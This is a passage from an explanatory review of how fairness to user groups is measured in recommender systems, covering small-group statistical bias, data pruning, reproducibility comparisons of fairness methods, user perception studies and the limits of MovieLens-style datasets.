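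The music data had 16,611 test users in 29 subgroups. The same model's F statistic was 2.188, well above the threshold of about 1.5, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gaps between subgroups. These gaps are still small compared with the differences between individuals. The F statistic and the number of users imply that subgroup membership accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in NDCG.

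#### Why small groups make the gap look bigger

Noise doesn't cancel out in a measure of spread. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average. For the variance between $K$ groups, the expected result is

$$\text{measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 ,$$

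where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s average. The remedy is to subtract the last term. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives the formula and sets any negative result to zero.

On MovieLens, the measured variance between subgroups is 0.055², or 0.003. The smallest subgroup has two members. If they vary as much as other users do, the subgroup's squared standard error is 0.330²/2 = 0.054. This is divided by 12, so the subgroup alone adds 0.0045 to the expected variance, which is more than the measured variance. The corrected estimate is therefore zero.

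This bias also makes it risky to compare different ways of grouping users. Rampisela and colleagues found that fairness got worse as they combined more attributes to form groups, and concluded that researchers should check intersectional groups, such as young working women. They may well be right, but combining attributes also makes the groups smaller, which would have produced the same pattern by chance.

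Researchers often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating a score on many random resamples of the same users. Lum and colleagues found that this fails for measures of spread, because noise already inflates them and resampling adds more. They therefore subtract both the original noise and the noise added by resampling. On a standard dataset of people's incomes, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

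#### Confidence intervals and very small groups

For two groups, a confidence interval is enough. With average scores $\bar x_M$ and $\bar x_W$, standard deviation $s$ and group sizes $n_M$ and $n_W$, the 95% interval is

$$(\bar x_M-\bar x_W) \pm 1.96\, s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_M}+\frac{1}{n_W}} .$$

If 28% of the 620 MovieLens test users were women, as in the full dataset, the margin of error would be about 0.06. A measured gap of 0.03 in men's favour would then be compatible with anything from a 0.03 advantage for women to a 0.09 advantage for men. Narrowing the margin to 0.02 would take about 2,100 women and 2,100 men.

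The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for very small groups, so *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches methods according to how much data there is. Its test is for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user got at least one relevant recommendation. If there are at least 30 people with each outcome both inside and outside the group, the test uses a standard confidence interval. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely and updates those probabilities with the available data.

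Some groups are too small for any test to show that they are worse off. Ferrara and colleagues call this a resolution limit. If 30% of the population gets the bad outcome, a group of ten needs at least six bad outcomes to show a disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets it, a group needs at least 35 members to show a disadvantage, even if all of them get the bad outcome. In *Stairway to Fairness*, at least 93% of the job seekers got no relevant recommendation with any single model, and the median subgroup had seven people. Even if nobody in a subgroup of that size got a relevant recommendation, the test could not show that the subgroup was treated worse than others.

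A result that is not statistically significant doesn't mean the group is treated fairly. Leaving small groups out would hide any problems they have, so it is better to report their confidence intervals, however wide, and combine several months of data to narrow them.

### Fair to groups but unfair to individuals

The main finding of *Stairway to Fairness* is that recommendations can be very fair to groups while being very unfair to individuals. Earlier work had mostly used different measures for group and individual fairness, which made them hard to compare. Rampisela and colleagues applied the same measures to both, including the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person has everything. These are the results for the most accurate film model and the same model on music.

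| Measure | Between subgroups | Between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Films: standard deviation of NDCG | 0.055 | 0.330 |
| Films: Gini index | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Music: standard deviation of NDCG | 0.149 | 0.380 |
| Music: Gini index | 0.162 | 0.462 |

Differences within groups were almost as large as differences between individuals overall, whichever attributes the researchers used to form the groups. The researchers also checked whether an individual measure could replace a group measure when users' attributes are unknown. No individual measure consistently ranked the recommenders in the same order as a group measure, so an operator needs both kinds of measure.

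Some of the contrast is arithmetic, because an average over 31 people will vary less than the people themselves do, even if the groups are random. Some of it also comes from luck in which items end up in the test data. In the first example in this section, every woman got an equally good list but had only two liked films in the test data. By chance, 55% of women would have a recall of 0, 39% would have 0.5, and 5% would have 1, for a standard deviation of 0.30.

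The finding still matters because a service that checks only group averages could miss thousands of badly served people in every group. Rampisela and colleagues recommend reporting differences within groups and between individuals alongside the group gap. Testing the same users on a second set of held-out items would help separate luck from real differences, since a badly served user should score badly both times. But someone with only two recorded films may not have enough data for a second test.

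### Removing inactive users

Researchers often prune the data by removing users with fewer than a set number of interactions. Pruning makes the data denser and each remaining user's score less noisy, but it also changes which users are evaluated.

Winter (2025), in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, measured how many users remain at different thresholds. These are the results for four datasets, covering visits to places, films, music and reviews of local businesses.

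| Dataset | At least 5 interactions | At least 10 | At least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places) | 75% | 59% | 35% |
| MovieLens (films) | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Amazon CDs | 28% | 15% | 7% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 14% | 5% | 2% |

On Yelp, the lowest threshold removed 86% of users but only 42% of interactions, so reporting only the share of interactions removed would make the pruning look much milder. These percentages overstate the effect on the original datasets because Winter first discarded ratings below four stars and randomly sampled three million interactions from each dataset. This reduced the average number of ratings per MovieLens user from 102 to 11, so many more people fell below each threshold.

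Pruning can also make a recommender look better than it is. When Winter trained and tested on users with at least 100 interactions, a method that relies on similar users scored 70% higher on average than it did without pruning, and one form of matrix factorisation scored 96% higher. This advantage largely disappeared when the models trained on pruned data were tested on unpruned data.

The thesis doesn't compare demographic groups, but pruning can easily hide a gap between them. Suppose light users have an average NDCG of 0.10 and heavy users have 0.30, whatever their age. If 60% of older people and 30% of younger people are light users, the averages are 0.18 for older people and 0.24 for younger people. Pruning the light users raises both averages to 0.30, and the gap of 0.06 disappears without anyone getting better recommendations. A similar effect could well occur in the Last.fm data that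 Neophytou and colleagues used, in which older people are more often light users.

*Stairway to Fairness* has the same weakness because it kept only users and items with at least five interactions, or at least 50 for music, and removed more users in later steps. MovieLens 1M already excludes users who rated fewer than 20 films, so results on that dataset provide little evidence about newcomers.

Researchers can prune the training data if that produces a better model, but they should test the model on every user who has at least one test item. Reporting how many members of each group the pruning removed, and giving separate results for light and heavy users, would show whether the pruning affects the gap between groups.

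### Missing averages and unreachable scores

Some measures can't be calculated when data are missing. Yao and Huang compare the average errors for women and men on each item. If no woman in the test data rated a film, the women's average is zero divided by zero. This will happen often for obscure films. If a quarter of all ratings come from women, a film with five test ratings has a 24% chance of having none from a woman.

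Code that replaces the missing error with zero treats the predictions for women as perfect, so all of the men's error counts as unfairness. Skipping the film avoids this, but limits the measure to better-known films. A third option is to add a small number to each group's count before dividing. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, add 2 when they average predictions over whole groups, which makes little difference with hundreds of people. On a single item, it can create a large false gap. If the prediction is 0.8 for everyone, the adjusted average is 0.8/3 = 0.27 for one woman and 80/102 = 0.78 for 100 men.

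A film can produce a misleading result even when both groups have rated it. The mean squared error on Yao and Huang's MovieLens data was 0.887, so a typical prediction was off by about 0.94 stars. If those errors were independent and neither group had an advantage, the average errors for women and men on a film with 10 women and 30 men in the test data would still differ by about 0.27 stars on average. Yao and Huang reported a value unfairness of 0.234 for the whole dataset. Some of that must be noise, though not necessarily all of it, because chance differences are smaller for films with more ratings.

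A sensible rule is to include only films with a minimum number of raters from each group, state how many films this excludes, and compare the score with the scores for random groups of the same sizes. Researchers can create these random groups by shuffling the gender labels many times and recalculating the score each time.

With other measures, even perfect recommendations can't reach the best score when a user has too few relevant items in the test data. Suppose each man has ten relevant films in the test data and each woman has two. With lists of ten, a perfect recommender gets a precision of 1.0 for men and 0.2 for women. Closing this gap would require giving men worse lists.

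*Stairway to Fairness* contains two more examples. One measure takes the average score of the worst-off quarter of subgroups. On the job data it was zero for every model and prompt, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Another, generalised cross entropy, was 0.028 for one model on MovieLens and about 660 for another, although the spreads between subgroups were only 0.055 and 0.085. On the music data, all eight scores were almost exact multiples of 113. The measure probably adds a large fixed amount for each subgroup with an average of zero, so it mostly counts those subgroups. The smallest music subgroup had one person, so a single list that scored zero could add 113.

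Even when a fairness score can be calculated, it can be hard to interpret. Rampisela describes two measures that both run from 0 to 1, where 0 is fairest. On the same set of recommenders, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1, so the systems look almost perfectly fair on one measure and quite unfair on the other. Rampisela works out the best and worst achievable scores for several measures of fairness to items, and the same approach is useful for users. A researcher can calculate these limits for the actual test data and report where the recommender falls between them.

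### Fairness that disappears on new data

Yao and Huang warn that when ratings are especially sparse, making a recommender fairer on its training ratings doesn't always make it fairer on held-out ones. They don't give a figure for how sparse the ratings must be for this to happen.

Laakom and colleagues call this fairness overfitting, and measure it as unfairness on new data minus unfairness on the training data. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The difference was largest with few training examples. Compared with ordinary training, some methods designed to improve fairness reduced the difference slightly, while others made it up to twice as large.

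Their mathematical limit on the difference also depends on the balance between the groups, through the term

$$\frac{1}{n_W+2}+\frac{1}{n_M+2} .$$

This is 0.038 with 50 women and 50 men, but 0.094 with 10 women and 90 men, even though the total is the same. These results are for classifiers, but recommenders have the same problem, often with only a few ratings per user.

The most direct test on a recommender is in *DifFaiRec* (Jiang and Fan, 2024). Jiang and Fan use a diffusion model, which learns to recover a user's ratings from a copy with random noise added. To make it fairer, they combine each user's data with a summary of the opposite group's ratings, so that the model depends less on the user's own group. This requires a good summary of each group, so they also tested the system with fewer women in MovieLens. The error gap in the table is the difference between women's and men's average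 prediction errors.

| Women removed | NDCG | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.559 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.553 | 0.022 |
| 70% | 0.549 | 0.029 |
| 90% | 0.544 | 0.051 |

The error gap more than doubled, while NDCG hardly changed. With 90% of the women removed, the remaining 170 or so make up less than 4% of users, so their recommendations have little effect on overall NDCG. The final gap is about the same as the 0.052 gap for DiffRec, a diffusion recommender with no fairness method.

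Jiang and Fan conclude that their method no longer works well in this extreme case. They are probably right, but DiffRec had all the women's data. Removing 90% of the women might also have widened the gap without a fairness method, so their method could still have been helping. Some of the increase may also be chance, since the measured gap between two groups tends to grow as one group shrinks.

Large models can fit their training data almost perfectly, so their training errors are close to zero for every group and a penalty on differences in error has little to correct. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for fair classification, therefore adjusts decision thresholds on validation data, which the model has not seen in training. A recommender's operator can similarly choose the fairness penalty weight that gives the best results on validation ratings, then measure the gap between groups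 once on a separate test set. The validation set needs enough members of the smaller group, or the operator will choose a weight that happens to suit a few people.

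## Do the methods work when tested side by side?

Most researchers who propose a fairness method compare it with doing nothing, using data and scores they picked. In 2022, Boratto and colleagues gave such methods the same test. They searched recent conferences and journals for methods that aim to make recommendations fairer to the people who receive them, and found 15 papers. They counted a method as reproducible if its code ran and needed only minimal changes to accept another dataset.

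Eight of the 15 papers passed. Only two of these, one on resampling and one on independence penalties, linked to complete code. For the other six, Boratto and colleagues got the code or its missing parts from the original researchers.

### Eight methods under one protocol

Boratto and colleagues ran all eight methods on MovieLens 1M and on a sample of Last.fm listening records with only 268 users. They grouped users by gender and then by age. They measured equity by the gap between the groups in NDCG or RMSE, and independence by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups' predicted scores. They tuned every recommender both with and without its fairness method, so that neither version had an advantage.

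The table shows some of the results by gender, before and after each method. A positive gap means that the larger group got better recommendations.

| Method and recommender | Data | Accuracy | Gap | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, PMF | MovieLens | RMSE 0.863 → 0.870 | 0.029 → 0.046 | 0.056 → 0.032 |
| Re-ranking, BiasedMF | MovieLens | NDCG 0.112 → 0.112 | 0.016 → 0.013 | 0.033 → 0.006 |
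| Resampling, UserKNN | MovieLens | NDCG 0.137 → 0.131 | 0.031 → 0.024 | 0.074 → 0.052 |
| Balanced neighbourhoods, SLIM | MovieLens | NDCG 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.032 → 0.115 |
| Balanced neighbourhoods, SLIM | Last.fm | NDCG 0.348 → 0.301 | −0.128 → 0.072 | 0.010 → 0.142 |
| Artificial users, ALS | Last.fm | RMSE 1.490 → 1.189 | −0.145 → −0.029 | 0.036 → 0.114 |

Accuracy usually changed very little. On MovieLens, most NDCG scores moved by 0.006 or less. There were larger changes elsewhere, such as with balanced neighbourhoods on Last.fm when users were grouped by age, where NDCG fell from 0.348 to 0.207. Overall, these results give little support to the common worry that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

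The fairness gains were often small too. Re-ranking narrowed the gender gap on MovieLens by 17% to 25% for the three matrix factorisation and neural models, with no measurable loss of NDCG. In Li and colleagues' own test on groceries, re-ranking had closed about two-thirds of the gap between heavy and light shoppers. After treatment, nine of the ten recommenders tested on MovieLens still gave men significantly better lists than women.

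#### Equity and independence rarely improved together

Distribution matching, one of Kamishima and colleagues' independence penalties, made predicted ratings for women and men more alike on MovieLens, as intended. But the gap in accuracy between the two groups grew by more than half.

With users grouped by age, the same penalty improved both scores, reducing the distance from 0.084 to 0.018 and the error gap from 0.039 to 0.031. In both tests, predictions for the smaller group got worse relative to those for the larger one. This widened the gap between women and men, because women already had less accurate predictions, but narrowed the age gap, because the smaller age group had started with more accurate ones. Overall error rose slightly in both cases, so the age gap probably narrowed because predictions for the smaller group got worse, rather than because those for the larger group improved.

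The methods reduced both the error gap and the distance, even slightly, in only eight of the 52 rating prediction tests and in none of the 26 on Last.fm.

The apparently better results for ranking come mostly from re-ranking. Of 40 ranking tests, 15 improved both scores, and 11 of those 15 were tests of re-ranking. The distances for re-ranking are suspicious because four quite different recommenders all ended up at exactly 0.006 on MovieLens, whether the groups were based on gender or age. This is probably because the re-ranker's output mostly records which items it selected, so the scores look alike for everybody. If so, the distance is a poor measure of whether women and men were recommended the same films.

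#### Some of the biggest gains came from repairing bad models

Adding artificial users cut the gender gap on Last.fm by 80%, the most impressive result in the table. But without them, the model predicted ratings less accurately than a non-personalised baseline that relies on average ratings. Its RMSE was 1.490 on a 1-to-5 rating scale, compared with 1.239 for the baseline.

Boratto and colleagues' results also include a second version of ALS (alternating least squares, a way to fit matrix factorisation), taken from another paper's code. Without a fairness method, it had an RMSE of 1.145 and a gap of 0.016. Switching to this version would have done more for accuracy and equity than adding artificial users did. FairGo, one of the adversarial methods, shows the same pattern. It cut the Last.fm gap from 0.151 to 0.038, but the model it was applied to had an RMSE of 1.609 before treatment.

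An operator should therefore compare a fairness method with the best ordinary recommender available, not only with the same model without the method.

#### The smaller group was not always worse off

On MovieLens, every untreated recommender gave women worse lists than men. On Last.fm, every one gave the smaller gender group better lists, and the difference was significant in seven of ten cases. Rating prediction was also more accurate for the smaller age group on both datasets. A method that simply favours the minority would therefore have increased some of these gaps.

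Balanced neighbourhoods overcorrected on Last.fm, turning an advantage of 0.128 for the smaller gender group into an advantage of 0.072 for the larger one. The gap in list quality between age groups on Last.fm widened in all ten tests, whatever the method. Few of those gaps were statistically significant to begin with, and many of the changes could be due to chance because there were only 268 users.

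As Boratto and colleagues say, these results don't rank the methods. They kept each method with the recommenders its inventors had used, because switching recommenders would have required major changes to the code. A difference between two methods may therefore come from the recommenders they were tested with. Some methods were also designed for other goals. Balanced neighbourhoods were meant to even out how often women and men see films of a desired genre, which neither the accuracy gap nor the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance measures.

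### Newer comparisons

Fairness methods have not become much easier to reproduce with language models. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) re-tested the prompt-rewriting method FACTER and again found it fairer than the baselines, with violation scores of 7.3 to 9.0 compared with 39.3 to 45.3. But when the model had to generate items itself, NDCG and recall were close to zero on both datasets, although the original study had reported strong results. The same project could not reproduce UP5, another method for language models, and had to quote the original figures.

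*Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2024) re-tested a method that changes the links in an interaction graph, with more encouraging results. The method improved both fairness and recommendation quality, and the gains grew as datasets got larger. Boratto and colleagues' small samples may therefore understate what some methods can do. They had to leave out a larger Last.fm dataset because several of their methods needed too much computing power.

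*Investigating User-Side Fairness in Outcome and Process for Multi-Type Sensitive Attributes* (2025, in the June 2026 issue of *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*) directly compares two families of methods, fairness penalties and adversarial learning. It tests them on outcome fairness, which means equally good recommendations for each group, and process fairness, which means keeping the sensitive attribute out of the process that produces the recommendations. The tests used four datasets and covered behavioural attributes such as activity, demographic ones such as gender and age, and psychological ones such as curiosity and the "big five" personality traits.

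Unfairness took different forms for different types of attribute. Adversarial learning had more potential to balance the two kinds of fairness, which is useful evidence for an operator who wants both. But the comparison somewhat favours adversarial learning, because it is trained to hide the attribute, while the usual penalty targets only outcomes. An operator who cares only about equity has less reason to prefer adversarial learning, given Vassøy and colleagues' findings on hidden attributes.

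### What users think of the results

Offline tests can't show whether people like the fairer recommendations. In a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, students preferred college major recommendations from a system that used gender over those from a debiased one. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) repeated the study in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* and suspected that the original comparison was flawed. The debiased system had apparently learned from 67% more data than the other system, which would explain why it was no less accurate. It also left out a term for each major's general popularity, so students may have been reacting to less popular suggestions rather than to less gendered ones.

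Krause and colleagues used 100 adult education courses, none of them job-specific. Their training data came from 284 people, who each made 40 choices, picking one of four courses each time. Tastes differed a lot. For example, when offered a class on baking a vegan Black Forest cherry cake, women picked it 38% of the time and men 9% of the time.

They compared three ways to remove gender from the recommendations. Projection is the vector correction that Islam and colleagues used. Subtraction takes the average woman's vector away from each woman's, and the average man's from each man's. Gender deconfounding, their own method, learns how much each gender's typical taste adds to a course's score:

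$$\text{score}_{ij} = u_i\cdot v_j + c_j + c_j^{\text{gender of } i} .$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors for user $i$ and course $j$, and $c_j$ is the course's general appeal. For the cherry cake, the last term is positive for women and negative for men. After training, the system drops this term for everyone, which puts the course about halfway between women's and men's tastes.

| Method | Average difference in a course's rank between women and men | Purity | NDCG |
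|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | – | 0.73 |
| Projection | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Subtraction | 1.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gender deconfounding | 1.43 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Purity is a correlation that is close to 1 when the courses that drop furthest in women's lists are the ones women like much more than men do, and likewise for men. A low score means that the method also reorders courses for other reasons, and projection's score of 0.35 suggests that it does this quite a lot. But Krause and colleagues designed the purity score, and it rewards exactly what their method does, so other researchers should test it on more data.

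They then recruited new participants, 378 women and 384 men, and randomly gave them either ordinary recommendations or ones from gender deconfounding. Each person made ten choices from half of the courses and got recommendations from the other half. Women were significantly more satisfied with the ordinary recommendations. Men were slightly more satisfied with the debiased ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants read a short explanation of gender bias, which made no significant difference to their ratings.

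An offline test would not have predicted this, since NDCG was the same with and without the method. There are at least two possible explanations. Women may have liked the courses that women tend to choose, or they may have preferred the ordinary system because 74% of the people in its training data were women, so it had learned their tastes better. Krause and colleagues suggest training on balanced data to find out. They also note that people might choose differently if they had to pay for a course or spend months on it.

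Users' judgements of fairness can also differ from offline scores, as Geninatti Cossatin, Maistro and Mauro (2026) found in *Investigating the Gap between Offline Metrics and Perceived Fairness*. They also tested changes to finished lists that were meant to be fairer to groups of items, and these had unexpected effects on different groups of users, particularly by age and education. Khan and Herder (2026) note earlier evidence that improving algorithmic fairness doesn't consistently make users feel that a system is fairer.

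The offline measures may still be right, because a user sees only her own list and can't notice that women's lists are on average worse than men's. Perceived fairness still matters, since people may stop using a system they think is unfair, but it can't replace a comparison between groups.

### Very few tests on live platforms

The most convincing test would randomly give some users a fairer recommender, then compare how well it serves each demographic group. There seem to be very few published tests of this kind. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that testing new methods on a working platform is costly and risky, and that academic researchers rarely get the chance. Companies can run such tests but often measure something other than fairness between groups. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of methods for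 systems that learn from their own recommendations, 54% of studies measured only performance. Live tests and industry studies were the most likely to use performance measures such as clicks.

The work on Meta's Variance Reduction System for adverts comes closest to the ideal test, but the independent evidence is mostly about race. Imana and colleagues found that the gender imbalance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs of adverts before the system made any adjustments.

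LinkedIn has published live results broken down by the gender of the people being recommended, not of the people who see the recommendations. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) reports a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, in which the company made the gender mix of the candidates on display match that of all qualified candidates. Measured skew in the top 100 fell almost to zero. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) covers a feature that suggests other members' profiles. A new version raised the share of invitations accepted from 20.3% to 23.4% when the suggested member was a woman, and from 21.9% to 25.1% when it was a man, so the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. LinkedIn could presumably also divide the results by the viewer's gender, which would show whether women and men get equally useful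 suggestions.

Outsiders can also audit live job sites. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes a dataset from four Chinese job boards. Researchers created fictitious profiles that differed only by gender and recorded the recommendations every two weeks. This method can reveal that a site treats women and men differently, but because the profiles are fictitious, it can't show whether anyone got a better job.

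Experiments with real job seekers are possible. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised trials with the French public employment service. They compared recommenders based on people's preferences, their chances of being hired, or both, and those that used both did best. The aim was to improve job seekers' welfare overall, not to close gaps between groups.

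Their model of job search nevertheless has an important lesson for measuring such gaps. It values a vacancy by

$$\Gamma = p\,\sigma\log\!\big(1+e^{\Delta/\sigma}\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance that an application succeeds, $\Delta$ is how far the job exceeds what would make it worth applying for, and $\sigma$ measures how much individual tastes vary. Suppose a job seeker has a 50% chance of applying for job A and a 73% chance of applying for job B, but an application has a 50% chance of success at A and only 10% at B. Job B gets more applications, yet A is worth about 2.6 times as much to her. If a site mostly showed jobs like A to women and jobs like B to men, application rates would suggest that men were better served, when in fact women were. A live test can therefore still mislead if it compares groups by clicks or applications alone.

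### What film and music data can't show about jobs and courses

Because there are so few live tests, most claims about fairness methods rest on a few public datasets. Vassøy and Langseth counted 27 works that used MovieLens data to study fairness to users with known sensitive attributes, and three that used Foursquare, which records visits to places. *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* attributes the field's narrow focus to a shortage of datasets with demographic information.

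Reusing the same data makes results easier to compare, but it also makes agreement between papers weaker evidence. MovieLens 1M has only about 1,700 women, who joined a film website more than 20 years ago. If their tastes are unusual, that will affect the results of every paper that uses the dataset. Researchers can also end up favouring methods that suit these particular users.

In Boratto and colleagues' tests, switching from film to music data was enough to reverse which gender group got better recommendation lists. So there is little reason to assume that a gap found on MovieLens would have the same direction on a job site, let alone the same size.

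Jobs and courses also differ from films in ways that affect the methods. Most people have had only a few jobs, so a job recommender has less data on each user. Vacancies are also limited, so if a system recommends the same programming job to many more women, each faces more competition, and fairer recommendations may lead to fewer new hires than expected. A woman may also skip an engineering job she would enjoy because she expects to be turned down, and predicting her clicks more accurately won't solve that problem.

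MovieLens is still useful for checking whether a method does what it was designed to do. If a fairness penalty can't narrow a gap between user groups there, where ratings are plentiful and users' genders are known, it probably won't work on sparser data either. But success on MovieLens is only weak evidence that the same method would help people find jobs or courses.

Better data can come from a small study. Krause and colleagues' training set contains 11,360 choices made by 284 people, and it records which courses each person was offered as well as which they picked. Researchers can therefore tell a course that women rejected from one they never saw, which isn't possible with most film and music data. A university or employment service could collect the same kind of data from its own users, with enough people in each group to measure a gap between groups.
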